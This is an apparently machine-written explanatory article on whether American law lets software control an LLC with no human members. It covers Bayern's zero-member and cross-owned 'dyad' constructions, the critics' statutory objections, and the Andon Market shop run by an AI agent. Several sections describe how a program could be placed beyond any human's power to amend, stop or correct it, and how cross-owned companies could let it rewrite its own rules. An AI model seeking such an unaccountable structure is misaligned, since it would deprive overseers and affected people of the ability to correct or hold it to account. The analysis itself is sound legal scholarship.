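# Legal entities controlled by AI without human members

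## What a legal entity is and what it means for AI to control one

A company is a legal entity, which means the law lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, separately from the people who set it up. Since 2014, legal scholars have argued over whether software could control a company with no human owner or manager, and so use it to buy a house or file a lawsuit. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that the American limited liability company already gives software this ability, or something very close to it, though he expects that a hundred lawyers asked whether this is possible would probably all say no.

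The argument depends mostly on a few ordinary ideas in company law and little on how AI works. One small company can illustrate these ideas.

### A company that owns a house

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds, as Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026): natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are non-human bodies to which the law grants rights and duties. Companies are the usual juridical persons, but temples in India and a river in New Zealand also qualify. *Autonomous Organizations*, by Bayern, uses personhood in a limited sense that covers only private-law capacities, namely making contracts, owning property, bringing and defending lawsuits, employing people and acting as someone's agent. A company can do all of this without having the right to vote or marry.

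Suppose Dana forms Elm House LLC in Delaware, and the company buys a house in Ohio to rent out. The deed is in the company's name, the company is the landlord, and if a tenant stops paying, the company sues. If the company borrows to repair the roof and cannot repay, the lender can claim the house and the money in the company's bank account but not Dana's savings, unless she guaranteed the loan. This protection is called limited liability. Courts can set it aside, or "pierce the corporate veil", when someone uses a company to commit fraud or injustice.

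Dana is the company's member, meaning its owner. She takes the profit and can sell her stake. A manager chooses tenants and orders repairs. Dana can do this work herself or give it to someone who owns no part of the company. Large corporations divide the roles in the same way between shareholders and directors. The division matters for software because a company's manager doesn't need to own a share of it.

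The limited liability company, or LLC, is an American legal form with unusually few fixed rules about who decides what. Its members write most of the rules themselves in a private contract called an operating agreement. The agreement could put one person in charge or, in Bayern's example, set up a structure as elaborate as the United States government, with a two-chamber board and separate adjudicators. It can also give a program's output legal effect. Some business owners already receive payments that software calculates using formulas nobody follows in detail, and their agreement makes the results binding. Dana's agreement might set the rent at whatever figure a certain program returns each month and require the company to accept any tenant the program approves. LLC law did not require the company to show this agreement to the person who sold it the house.

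Delaware requires Elm House to name a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that receives lawsuits and official notices on the company's behalf. The agent forwards these documents and makes no business decisions. Dana would probably pay a commercial firm a yearly fee for the service.

Anti-money-laundering law is concerned with a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. If Dana put a holding company between herself and Elm House, she would still be Elm House's beneficial owner. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) recounts that the United States and 36 other countries had agreed that their authorities should be able to obtain accurate information about beneficial owners. The concept assumes that some human ultimately owns or controls each company.

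The house is in Ohio, but the company was formed in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governs the company's internal matters, such as who counts as a member, who may manage, and what happens when the last member leaves. Ohio law still governs the lease, building standards and property tax. A founder can therefore choose the company law of almost any jurisdiction, wherever the business will operate. Bayern infers that if one jurisdiction permits companies without humans, those companies will probably be able to do business in others.

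### Three arrangements that look alike

"AI-run company" is a loose term for any company in which software makes the business decisions, regardless of who owns it. LoPucki uses a much stricter term, "algorithmic entity", for a legal entity that an algorithm controls. An algorithm controls an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program, as long as that person can no longer modify it.

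In an algorithmic entity, software makes the decisions, so having no owner is also not enough to meet the definition. Some American nonprofit corporations have no members, and their directors choose their own successors. LoPucki counts these corporations as autonomous because nobody outside the board can overrule it, but the board members who make the decisions are human.

Elm House could come under the control of software in more than one way, and accounts of the subject often run them together.

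Dana might remain the sole member and let software run everything. This human-owned, AI-run company raises the fewest legal doubts, since everyone accepts that an LLC may have a single member. Dana can switch the program off, rewrite the agreement or wind the company up, and a court looking for someone to answer for the company can start with Dana. The software does not control Elm House under LoPucki's test, even if Dana rarely checks on it.

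Bayern thinks that Dana's ownership may matter little if she has signed a contract never to change the operating agreement, because the program can then run the company without any check from her. This is a good point about daily business but a weaker one about a crisis. The person to whom Dana made the promise can usually release her from it, and a judge can still summon her.

Alternatively, Dana could form a second company, Oak House LLC, make each company the sole member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each company would then have exactly one member, as an ordinary LLC may, but tracing the ownership would never lead to a human. Bayern devised this form of cross-ownership, and LoPucki calls such a pair of companies a "dyad". LoPucki doubts some of Bayern's other readings of the statutes but accepts that this one can work.

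Or Dana could leave, with nobody to take her place. Elm House would then be a memberless entity, called a zero-member LLC in American terms. The company would still own the house and the program would still set the rent, but there would be no member to amend the agreement. Lawyers who read the statutes disagree mainly about whether a company can survive for long without members.

An owner might have legitimate reasons to give up control of a company. Bayern gives the example of a philanthropist who wants to fund every grant proposal that meets certain verifiable criteria and trusts a fixed procedure more than future employees, who may turn out to be corrupt or incompetent. A company that nobody can redirect makes that commitment credible. The same feature would suit a founder who wanted to finance terrorism or manipulate share prices, both of which LoPucki lists as possible motives.

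### Why the software needs neither personhood nor intelligence

In all of these arrangements, the company is the legal person and the program is its property. The program cannot hold title or sign a deed, and no court or legislature has to decide that it can, because the operating agreement treats the program's outputs as the company's decisions. The company is the one that owns property and sues. Bayern says that the software "inhabits" the company.

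To file a lawsuit, for instance, the program would have the company hire a lawyer. The company would be the plaintiff, and the lawyer would appear in court. LoPucki notes that human agents and employees could likewise open a bank account or meet customers on the company's behalf, so the program's lack of a body is no great obstacle.

Contract law already covers deals that programs conclude. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, validates them without treating the machine as a person. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. When a program accepts a tenant for Elm House, the company is the writer, and the lease is valid whether or not a human is behind the company.

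The dispute over ownerless companies is therefore separate from the better-known debate about whether AI systems should become legal persons themselves. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could create such a status, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. One of his reasons is that AI systems are not analogous to companies, because a company is a group of humans whose decisions ultimately lead back to human agents and shareholders. That description fits Elm House while Dana owns it, but it would not fit a cross-owned or memberless Elm House, which would keep the form of a company after the humans had gone. Chesterman's worry about people hiding behind an artificial person would, if anything, apply more strongly to such a company.

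The state can dissolve a company that an AI controls, but it might not have a similar power over an AI that was itself a legal person. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) contrasts human beings, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke, with corporate persons, which the state creates and can dissolve. On this account, the state already has an off-switch for an AI that acts through a company. This seems right as a description of the state's legal power, but dissolving the company would not by itself stop the program, and somebody would still have to find the assets.

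The software also does not have to be clever. Bayern's technique requires only a system with a verifiable physical state, so that a court can later establish what the system "decided". He says it would work equally well for an animal. One of his examples is a network of vending machines that take Bitcoin, run by a program that pays people to install and stock the machines after checking that they have done so. LoPucki estimated that such a program could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, might support itself within months, and could then continue for years, until circumstances changed in a way it could not handle.

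Better AI widens the range of businesses that software can run and makes it more likely that one of those businesses will last. To run a complex business, LoPucki had in mind a system like IBM's Watson, which had cost an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion to develop. Eight years later, a startup put a commercial language model in charge of a shop.

### Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a company that studies how autonomous AI behaves in real settings, signed a three-year lease on the space. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company asked an AI agent named Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a payment card and access to the internet. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices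 and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist.

Luna also recruited the staff. The founders told Good Morning America, in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), that they only watched while Luna advertised the jobs, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made several offers. Some offers came after three minutes. By late April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales. Rent was around $7,500 a month, and in August the shop had still not made a profit.

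The shop's website, Andon Market, advertised the shop as "AI-owned" and gave Luna the title of owner, which has no legal effect. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent claimed to be the owner but also said the shop was "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." The second answer fits the other facts, since Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs everyone who works there, on guaranteed pay.

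It is harder to tell how much Luna decides alone, partly because Luna generated some of the evidence. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, Luna ordered tinned seafood and changed staff schedules without prior human approval, but referred a broken checkout tool to "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. The Sherwood News interview gives a longer list of matters for the board, including large capital spending, policy changes and even changes to opening hours.

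The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, is better evidence. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually stepped in, told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, speaking at a Fortune conference in June, described the company's shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". That may be fair for choosing stock such as the tinned seafood, but it isn't for the dismissal. Andon Market falls well short of LoPucki's definition of control.

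Turning the shop into an ownerless business would not require changing Luna's software. Andon Labs would move the lease, the bank account and the employment contracts into a new LLC, write an operating agreement that gives legal effect to Luna's outputs, and withdraw as member. After that, nobody would have standing authority to tell Luna to look up its attendance policy.

### Where the views part

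Bayern holds that American law already permits that last step. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), he answered doubts about his reading of the LLC statutes. His critics reply that the statutes allow a company to have no members only briefly, and that courts would refuse to read them more broadly. LoPucki thinks software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, but considers this a serious danger and wants governments to prevent it. A fourth proposal is to license AI-run companies and require each to have a named owner. Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act would do this, but legislators had not yet introduced it when Quinn described it in November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

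Bayern and his critics could settle much of their disagreement by reading statutes, in America and elsewhere, though how a court would rule is partly a guess. Besides a permissive statute, the case for prohibition depends on which rights an ownerless company could actually use, whether banks, registries and registered agents would refuse to deal with it, and whether a court could punish or dissolve it once it was running. Licensing under a named owner works only if founders cannot easily get a less demanding charter somewhere else, so its supporters must consider how hard jurisdictions would compete to sell one.

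## The argument that American law already allows a company with no members

In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’* (2021), Bayern explains that two observations led him to the idea. A colleague did not know his own salary and was due a pay rise that a bulk computer process would carry out. Possibly no human knew the new figure, but the employer still owed it. Bayern had also noticed that American company law had become loose enough for an LLC to operate with no human members. If a program can determine what an organisation owes, and the organisation can exist without members, then a program might govern it alone.

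Bayern first published the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), when Bitcoin had already given programs a way to hold and spend money without a bank. Ownerless companies were already a thought experiment among lawyers. In 1986, for example, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Bayern turned the idea into steps that a founder could follow with ordinary paperwork. He had worked as a programmer before he studied law. *Shawn Bayern CV* (2026) lists publications on the subject up to this year.

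### Agreements as algorithms

Contracts often contain conditions. In Bayern's example, a seller must deliver 500,000 sporks, provided that it has access to that many on 2 July. A programmer would write this condition as an if-statement: if the supply is adequate, the seller has a duty to deliver. Contract law lets the parties make a condition as complicated as they like, as long as someone can verify whether it holds. A condition can therefore refer to the output of a program.

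In the operating agreement of Elm House, Dana's rule about rents and tenants might read:

> On the first day of each month the company shall set the rent at the figure that the program in Schedule 1 returns, and it shall offer a lease to every applicant whom the program marks "approved".

The program's output is a fact, like the seller's stock of sporks, and the clause attaches a duty to it. If the log for 1 June shows $1,850, the company must charge $1,850. Bayern requires the program's state to be verifiable because a judge would have nothing to enforce without a reliable log. A broader clause could commit Elm House to buy, sell, hire or sue whenever the program returns an instruction to do so.

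Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, states the general premise as "agreements are isomorphic with algorithms". However, many contracts depend on words like "reasonable", which a judge has to interpret, and it is doubtful that anyone could rewrite all of them as code. Bayern's argument requires only that a contract can adopt a program's output, and contracts already do. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, writes that agreements in which an algorithm determines a party's obligations are common in the high-speed trading of financial products.

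Bayern considers a possible objection, suggested by Scholz's work, that an open-ended promise to do whatever a program returns may be too indefinite to enforce. He answers that American courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a drafter can make the clause as definite as necessary. He also knows of no conventional doctrine that cancels a duty merely because a court would have to work hard to determine what it requires.

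An ordinary contract can bind only people or companies that already exist, but an LLC statute creates a new legal person and lets an operating agreement direct it. Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, contrasts this with the classical corporation, which acted through a board of directors. In his view, a contract can now effectively own property and enter into other contracts.

Corporations are less suitable for this purpose. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation laws, shareholders can agree to abolish the board, but somebody must still hold voting shares. Bayern thinks a sole shareholder could probably revoke such an agreement at will.

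### The zero-member LLC

To use Bayern's main construction, Dana would form Elm House LLC and become its only member. She would have the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines. She would transfer to it the computers that run the program and any intellectual property that might let someone else control the program. Then she would withdraw as a member without naming a successor.

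The program could now have Elm House buy a second house, borrow against the first or sue a tenant. Bayern adds that the company could join a partnership or hold shares in a corporation. No member would remain to amend the agreement, so unless Dana had given an outsider a say over amendments, the terms she wrote would stay in force until a court or legislature intervened.

Nearly all of this is routine. Lawyers accept that one person can own an LLC and that an LLC can own computers. The argument works only if the company survives Dana's withdrawal.

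Bayern illustrates that step with an ordinary family LLC, into which two parents put their assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the sole member. When the survivor dies, the children who meet a certain criterion have thirty days to elect to join, during which the company may have no members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that more than twenty states have used for their own statutes, lets a company go 90 consecutive days without a member before it dissolves. Bayern reads the 90 days as a default that the operating agreement can extend or remove. He suspects that nobody would object to employees running the family company during the thirty days.

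The family example is good evidence that a company can outlive its last member for a while. The claim that it can do so permanently depends on Bayern's reading of the default rule, which his critics reject. Bayern was more cautious when he wrote with five European scholars. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that state LLC statutes often "do not permit or envision" this type of independent entity, and they call the result of the steps only "potentially" perpetual.

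Because of the internal affairs doctrine, Bayern's argument has to hold in only one state. A company usually has to register before it does business in another state, but Bayern notes that companies often fail to, with little consequence except that they cannot sue in that state's courts until they register. Registration does not ordinarily affect who the members are.

### Two companies that own each other

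Founders who would rather not test the 90-day rule can use cross-ownership. Elm House and Oak House would each have an operating agreement that defers to the software, and Dana would have the two companies admit each other as members before she left them both. Each company would always have a member, so the rule for memberless companies would never apply.

The software would have the same practical powers as in a zero-member LLC, and it might also be able, in effect, to change its own rules. Members can ordinarily amend an operating agreement, so the software could direct Oak House and Elm House to rewrite each other's agreements unless Dana's drafting prevented it.

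This construction depends on whether two companies may be each other's only member. Corporate law has long restricted similar circular ownership, because directors could use it to vote themselves into permanent control. In Delaware, for example, a corporation cannot vote shares in itself, and another corporation that it controls cannot vote those shares either. Bayern finds no such restriction in the typical LLC statute. He adds that neither company would need to vote, because the operating agreements already settle who decides.

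Cross-ownership is therefore harder to challenge in court. Even if a judge rejected Bayern's reading of the 90-day rule, each of the two companies would still have one member, as the statute requires. To invalidate the arrangement, the judge would need a legal principle for looking past the circular ownership to the lack of a human member. The founder could also form the companies in different states, which might make it harder for an opponent to obtain documents or find a court with jurisdiction over both.

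### Members without power

Bayern's other models keep human members but leave them little or no power. The third chapter of *Autonomous Organizations* distinguishes formal from substantive legal personhood, which helps explain these models, since software may have substantive control of a company that humans still formally own.

If Dana stays on as a passive owner, the program runs Elm House only as long as she chooses not to interfere. Bayern suggests restraining her by making the operating agreement hard to amend. The uniform act lets the agreement provide that it can be amended only with an outsider's approval or once some condition is met, and a drafter can choose a condition that is unlikely ever to be met.

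A founder could also add so many members that they cannot act together. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 widely scattered members, chosen largely at random, who each receive a nominal sum for joining. At least 990 members must approve any new business decision or amendment. Eleven refusals would therefore block a proposal, and the founder pays 20 members to promise that they will always vote no. Bayern calls these obstacles "vetogates", political scientists' term for the points at which opponents can stop a bill. In a cheaper version, four supporters of the project remain as members, require unanimity for any interference with the program, and sign contracts promising not to interfere or seek the company's dissolution.

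The members of these companies could still legally change the agreement. Four friends might well agree to do so and share out the assets, but 990 strangers almost certainly would not. Both versions rely on LLC statutes, which let members write their own voting rules and usually don't require an annual meeting.

They are vulnerable to deadlock because many statutes let a member ask a court to dissolve a company that cannot function. Judges seldom grant such requests. In a 2010 case that Bayern cites, a New York appellate court considered whether the company could still operate under its agreement and achieve its purpose. Elm House would probably pass that test if the program kept renting out houses, even if its members could not agree on anything.

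Software might also use the series LLC, a form available in Delaware. Its operating agreement can create internal compartments, called series, each with its own assets, debts and purpose. Bayern thinks the essence of the form may be that it lets people create many legal entities without going back to the government each time. A program could put each house it bought into a new series. Adding series does not remove the humans, though, because whoever can amend the main agreement keeps control.

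Trusts for the care of a pet are similar to these models but older. Bayern regards such trusts as algorithms that human trustees carry out.

The founder could also set up a company that has no real member and falsely name one. Operating agreements are private, so an opponent would have to discover the deception and then prove it. Bayern cites this as a reason to think that nobody could stop software from using companies. He may be right about enforcement, but the ease of breaking a rule is not evidence that the law permits a company with no members.

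### How much the last member matters

Bayern also argues that the memberless company is only a small step beyond companies that everyone accepts. He starts from the case in which Dana still owns Elm House but has promised to leave the program alone. He then asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so never act. The program sets the same rent in every case. Bayern sees no fundamental difference between a business that many people run by fixed procedures and one that some people have entrusted to software, and he suggests that conventional companies may be "a quaint form of artificial intelligence".

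The history of the one-person company supports Bayern's argument. Lawyers once regarded such companies as a dubious loophole, and a 1938 article he quotes found that hardly any statute expressly authorised them, but they are now among the most ordinary forms of business.

This argument works well against a rule that depends on how much the software decides, because autonomy comes in degrees and a court would struggle to say how much is too much. It works less well against a rule that counts members, because the difference between one member and none is easy to see. However, two companies that own each other would satisfy such a rule without any human owner.

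Bayern gives the last human more weight in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, written the same year he called a sole member's power to amend the agreement "formalistic". There he says that the software gets "no new meaningful freedom" if the founder stays attached, since the founder could rewrite everything and keep the gains. If so, the founder's departure changes a great deal. The continuity argument is much more persuasive for going from a thousand powerless members to none than for going from Dana to none.

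### Expected benefits and conceded limits

Bayern expects credible commitments to be useful beyond the philanthropist's grant fund. He suggests that a publisher could let an independent automated broker license its books, so that authors need not worry about the publisher interfering. An industry could set up a body that certifies the reliability of cloud-computing services by formula, with no official to corrupt. Bayern and colleagues describe a perpetual archive, modelled on the Internet Archive, whose founder trusts software more than a succession of human managers to preserve the collection.

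In 2014 Bayern also hoped for lower prices, because a network of vending machines without an owner would not need to make a profit. Whether prices fell would depend on the program's instructions, and a founder could just as easily instruct it to accumulate money.

The public might benefit too, because a company can be sued. A program that trades in Bitcoin outside any legal form may have no owner, address or known location, so if it breaks a contract with a supplier, the supplier may have nobody to sue. Bayern proposes that states let such programs have a perpetual LLC if they pay a yearly fee, provide a digital address for lawsuits and satisfy any judgments against them.

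The developer has less reason to accept this bargain than it might seem, because limited liability does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. Someone who negligently releases a dangerous program could be liable with or without a company. To make the form more attractive, Bayern suggests that future statutes might attribute the program's wrongs to the company instead of the developer. Victims would then bear any losses the company could not afford to pay.

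Bayern concedes several other limits. A company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, and in 2014 he doubted that software could respond to one. He later proposed keeping a lawyer on retainer with authority only to defend the company. This limit matters less now that an AI agent can recruit shop staff by phone, as Luna did in San Francisco.

Other problems do not shrink as software improves. One is what lawyers call dead-hand control, in which a founder's instructions govern property long after the founder's death. Another is that an operating agreement may fit its circumstances badly after "years, decades, or centuries", when no member remains to update it. Fraud is a third problem, because it depends on intent and a program may not intend anything. Bayern responds in the book that intent should matter much less in private law. In *Business Law Beyond Business* he also accepts that companies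 can hide their owners, and suggests that public records might track the humans who act as their nominees.

He considers these problems real but solvable, partly because courts have experience with company agreements that have gone wrong. They can dissolve a company, oversee it, or correct the text of its agreement. But many of those cases begin when a member complains that the others have treated him unfairly or that the company is deadlocked. A zero-member LLC has no member to complain, so the state or an outsider with a legal claim would have to bring the case.

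## The argument that statutes and courts would stop it

The dispute over the zero-member LLC is about what happens after Dana leaves Elm House. Matthew Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a company stops being an LLC once it has no members, and that courts would not let software keep running it. He had already made this case in blog posts in 2017, and *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* is Bayern's reply.

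Much of the exchange concerns definitions and what judges would tolerate. The statutes' dissolution provisions matter more, and they support Bayern's argument in some states and weaken it in others.

### What the dissolution sections require

A company that dissolves first enters a period called winding up, in which somebody pays its debts and sells its property, and ceases to exist only afterwards. Some rules about dissolution are mandatory, while others are defaults that the operating agreement can override. A founder who wants a permanent memberless company needs the rule that dissolves companies without members to be a default.

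Under the Revised Uniform LLC Act, the 90-day rule appears to be a default that an operating agreement can change. Section 105(c) lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule is not among them. In their comment on the dissolution section, the drafters describe every ground as a default except dissolution by a court or by state administrators. Scherer had argued that an agreement could not govern when a company must dissolve, because the act does not expressly authorise it to. Bayern's argument is much stronger, since the act gives agreements a broad scope and then lists the exceptions. Dana could replace the 90 days with 90 years, or delete the rule.

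State legislatures do not always copy the model exactly. Florida's version, in the Florida Senate's *Events causing dissolution* (2023), keeps the 90 days but lets people who hold only a right to the company's payouts prevent dissolution by agreeing to admit a new member. According to the Florida Senate's analysis of the bill behind that statute, Florida also lengthened the list of rules that no agreement can override. A founder would therefore have to check each state's list.

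Delaware, where Dana formed Elm House, has a different rule. Under section 18-801 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a company dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set in its agreement. The last member's personal representative, such as an executor, can agree to continue the company and either become a member or name someone else. The agreement can also provide for admitting a new member after the last one leaves. In both cases, the law treats the new member as having joined when the last one left. The agreement can lengthen the period and choose the new member, but nothing in the section lets it waive the need for one.

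New York's rule is similar. Bayern has cited it as explicit permission for an LLC to exist without members for 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides, but the quotation stops before a condition. Under section 701 of the New York State Senate's *Limited Liability Company Law* (2014), the company continues only if, within that period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to admit a new member. The phrase "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement" introduces this provision for continuing the company, and it more naturally means that an agreement can restrict or remove the provision, although Bayern could read it as permission to drop the condition.

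| Statute | What happens when the last member leaves | What the agreement can change | Can the founder contract out of dissolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Uniform LLC Act | The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members | The period, or the whole rule | Yes, according to the drafters' comment |
| Delaware, section 18-801 | The company dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days | The length of the period, and who joins and how | No, but the founder can allow much longer for a new member to join |
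| New York, section 701 | The company dissolves unless the last member's representative agrees within 180 days to continue it with a new member | The length of the period, and arguably more | Probably not |

Dana might try to exploit the flexible period by setting it at 500 years. Until a member joined or the 500 years ran out, nobody could be sure whether Elm House had dissolved. Rather than wait, a judge might well treat the company as dissolved from the day she left.

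Delaware also lets the agreement decide how the new member joins, and a more careful drafter could use this. Dana's agreement might provide that Oak House LLC becomes a member of Elm House as soon as the program outputs an instruction to admit it. If somebody challenged Elm House, the program would admit Oak House, and Elm House would count as having had a member all along. This clause fits the wording of section 18-801 much better than one that leaves the company without a member forever, although a judge might still object to its purpose.

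Section 18-806 also lets an agreement set its own method for revoking a dissolution before the company files its certificate of cancellation. Dana could write the agreement so that an instruction from the program revokes the dissolution. This would probably achieve little on its own, because a company that still had no member would immediately meet the condition for dissolving again.

### Definitions, managers and missing parties

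Scherer's main argument about New York is that a company without members would not fit the statute's definition of an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the dissolution section plainly allows for an interval without members.

He compares the argument to an older one about partnerships, which the uniform partnership act defines as associations of two or more persons. Robert Hillman argued that a partnership must therefore dissolve when only one partner remains. Donald Weidner, who had been the Uniform Law Commission's reporter for that act, replied that Hillman was treating a definition as a dissolution rule. The Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, has instructed its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

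This is a good answer to the claim that a company stops being an LLC the moment its last member leaves, but it does not show that the company can remain without members forever. In New York, the section that Bayern uses to override the definition also calls for a new member.

Scherer also reads the uniform act as requiring either members or managers to run the company. Bayern responds that the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed. Every LLC therefore belongs to one category or the other, even if it has no members or managers. Scherer finds further support in the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager, which he calls a "legislative Freudian slip". The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies for decades and legislators often use the same pronouns for creditors or applicants that may be companies.

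According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, the managers of a corporation must be human beings, but other firms may have any legal person as a manager. A program is not a legal person, so it could not hold the office of manager even in an LLC. The Delaware Code's definition of "person" covers humans, companies, trusts, governments and many other bodies, but does not mention software. Bayern's construction avoids this problem because the program holds no office and acts only through the operating agreement.

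That makes the agreement's status more important. A contract needs parties, but after Dana leaves, nobody who made the agreement remains in the company, and no member can complain if the company breaks it. One answer is that a sole member's agreement already has no second human party, yet the law accepts single-member companies. Bayern also mentions Minnesota, whose statute provides for a company that has an operating agreement but no members yet.

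The Minnesota provision is for shelf companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. Minnesota's 90-day period can start only after the first member has joined. North Carolina removed its requirement that a company have "one or more initial members." The uniform act's drafters debated shelf companies and chose to allow them. Bayern considers Virginia the clearest case, because its statute lets a company begin without members and, on his reading, sets no default time limit for replacing the last member to leave.

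These provisions show that American legislators had imagined a company without members. They give weaker support for the idea that a company can remain without members permanently. A shelf company normally does no business while it waits for an owner, and Bayern accepts that this is different from software running a business indefinitely. Someone who believes an agreement needs parties can accept that the parties may join late and still deny that the agreement can govern after they have all left for good.

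### Reading the statutes by purpose

The critics' best argument may be that judges often interpret a statute by its purpose and can refuse a literal reading that would produce an absurd result. New York's rule refers to the last member's legal representative and gives that person six months to act, which suggests that legislators were thinking of executors and heirs who need time to take over a business. A founder who extends this grace period to 500 years is using it to do without owners altogether. Scherer calls the result absurd and cites a dictionary definition of law as something that orders human activities and relations.

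Bayern agrees that courts should avoid literal readings with bad consequences, but he replies that nobody has identified the bad consequence here. He imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. Bayern asks whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money, or whether the state should seize the house and auction it. An online business might have completed millions of transactions by the time anyone objected. If the software commits fraud or causes other harm, Bayern thinks the law should deal with that harm directly, as it does when people misuse ordinary LLCs.

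The judge's task is easier than the example suggests. A court could declare the company dissolved without undoing any past sale, and the winding-up period exists partly so that creditors are paid and buyers keep what they bought. Bayern himself stresses how much a company can do after dissolution. Modern statutes let a dissolved company sue and sell property. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision that described dissolution as a company's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed it the next year. Bayern adds that winding up can take years and that software could direct it.

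In Delaware, however, the people winding up a company have a limited task. Section 18-803 lets them conduct lawsuits, close the business gradually, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains. If Elm House were dissolved, the program could sell the company's house, but buying another to rent out would be hard to justify as part of closing the business.

Bayern is more persuasive about who would bring the case. Neighbours who dislike living beside a robot's house have suffered no obvious legal wrong. Section 18-802 of the Delaware Code allows only a member or manager to ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to dissolve a company that can no longer carry on business under its agreement. In the SolarReserve case, which LexBlog reports, a firm whose agreement expressly denied it membership asked a Delaware court to dissolve the company on grounds of fairness.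 The court refused to treat the firm as a member.

The question could still reach a judge indirectly. If Elm House sued a tenant for unpaid rent, the tenant's lawyer might argue that the company had dissolved and that nobody had authority to sue on its behalf. A bank that had lent Elm House money might make the same argument in a dispute over the house.

The judge's answer would depend partly on how closely the judge followed the text. Kentucky Business Entity Law (2025) reports an appeal over a company whose agreement had no terms for expelling a member. The lower court had let a majority expel one, and the appeal court held that this was an error because the statute contained no such ground. An equally strict reading would support Bayern in a state that had adopted the uniform act's 90-day rule as a default, but would count against him in Delaware or New York, where the text requires a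 new member. Losing in those two states would not defeat his argument, since a founder needs only one favourable state.

### What Scherer concedes about cross-ownership

Most of these objections do not apply to two companies that own each other, because neither is ever without a member. Delaware's definition of "person" expressly includes an LLC, so Oak House can be a member of Elm House. The arrangement also satisfies New York's definition, which requires one or more persons. Each operating agreement still has a member as a party.

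Bayern cites Scherer himself as accepting that such alternatives would work in practice. In the first of his 2017 posts, on New York, Scherer wrote that he saw no provisions that "would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". This concedes a point about the wording of the statute, but because he wrote "obviously", he could still argue that a court should disregard the two companies because no human is behind them. The objection from purpose applies to cross-ownership as much as to the zero-member LLC.

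Delaware's LLC statute declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", so a judge there who took that course would have to explain why the policy did not protect the arrangement. The critics could reply that freedom of contract exists to benefit people who make contracts, and that here nobody is left to benefit. Neither side has a precedent for a pair of companies like this.

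The arrangement also depends on Oak House continuing to exist. If it ceased to exist, perhaps because the program missed a filing, Elm House would lose its only member, and Bayern would again have to defend the idea of an LLC with no members.

### What officials and courts have said

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC, because of the various "human touches" in the state's corporate rules. She was speaking to the state's AI commission, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, and also said that agents could be used to raise money or buy companies. Her remarks came soon after the Delaware Governor's Office (2025) announced in July 2025 that the governor had signed a resolution to develop a programme for testing AI.

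Her remark was about forming a company. In Bayern's construction, a human forms the company and then leaves, so the remark does not contradict him. She was also speaking informally, and told the same meeting that officials had far more questions than answers.

A year later she signed an article with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the private side of Delaware's testing programme. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) refers to a 2023 essay in which Nay argued that several states have no law clearly ruling out a company that an AI agent runs on its own. The article presents this as Nay's argument, not as the state's official view. Still, it would be odd for the Secretary of State to sign it if she thought the argument plainly wrong. Legislators may address the matter, but state representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight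 Delaware (2026) that they would not consider the draft bill until 2027.

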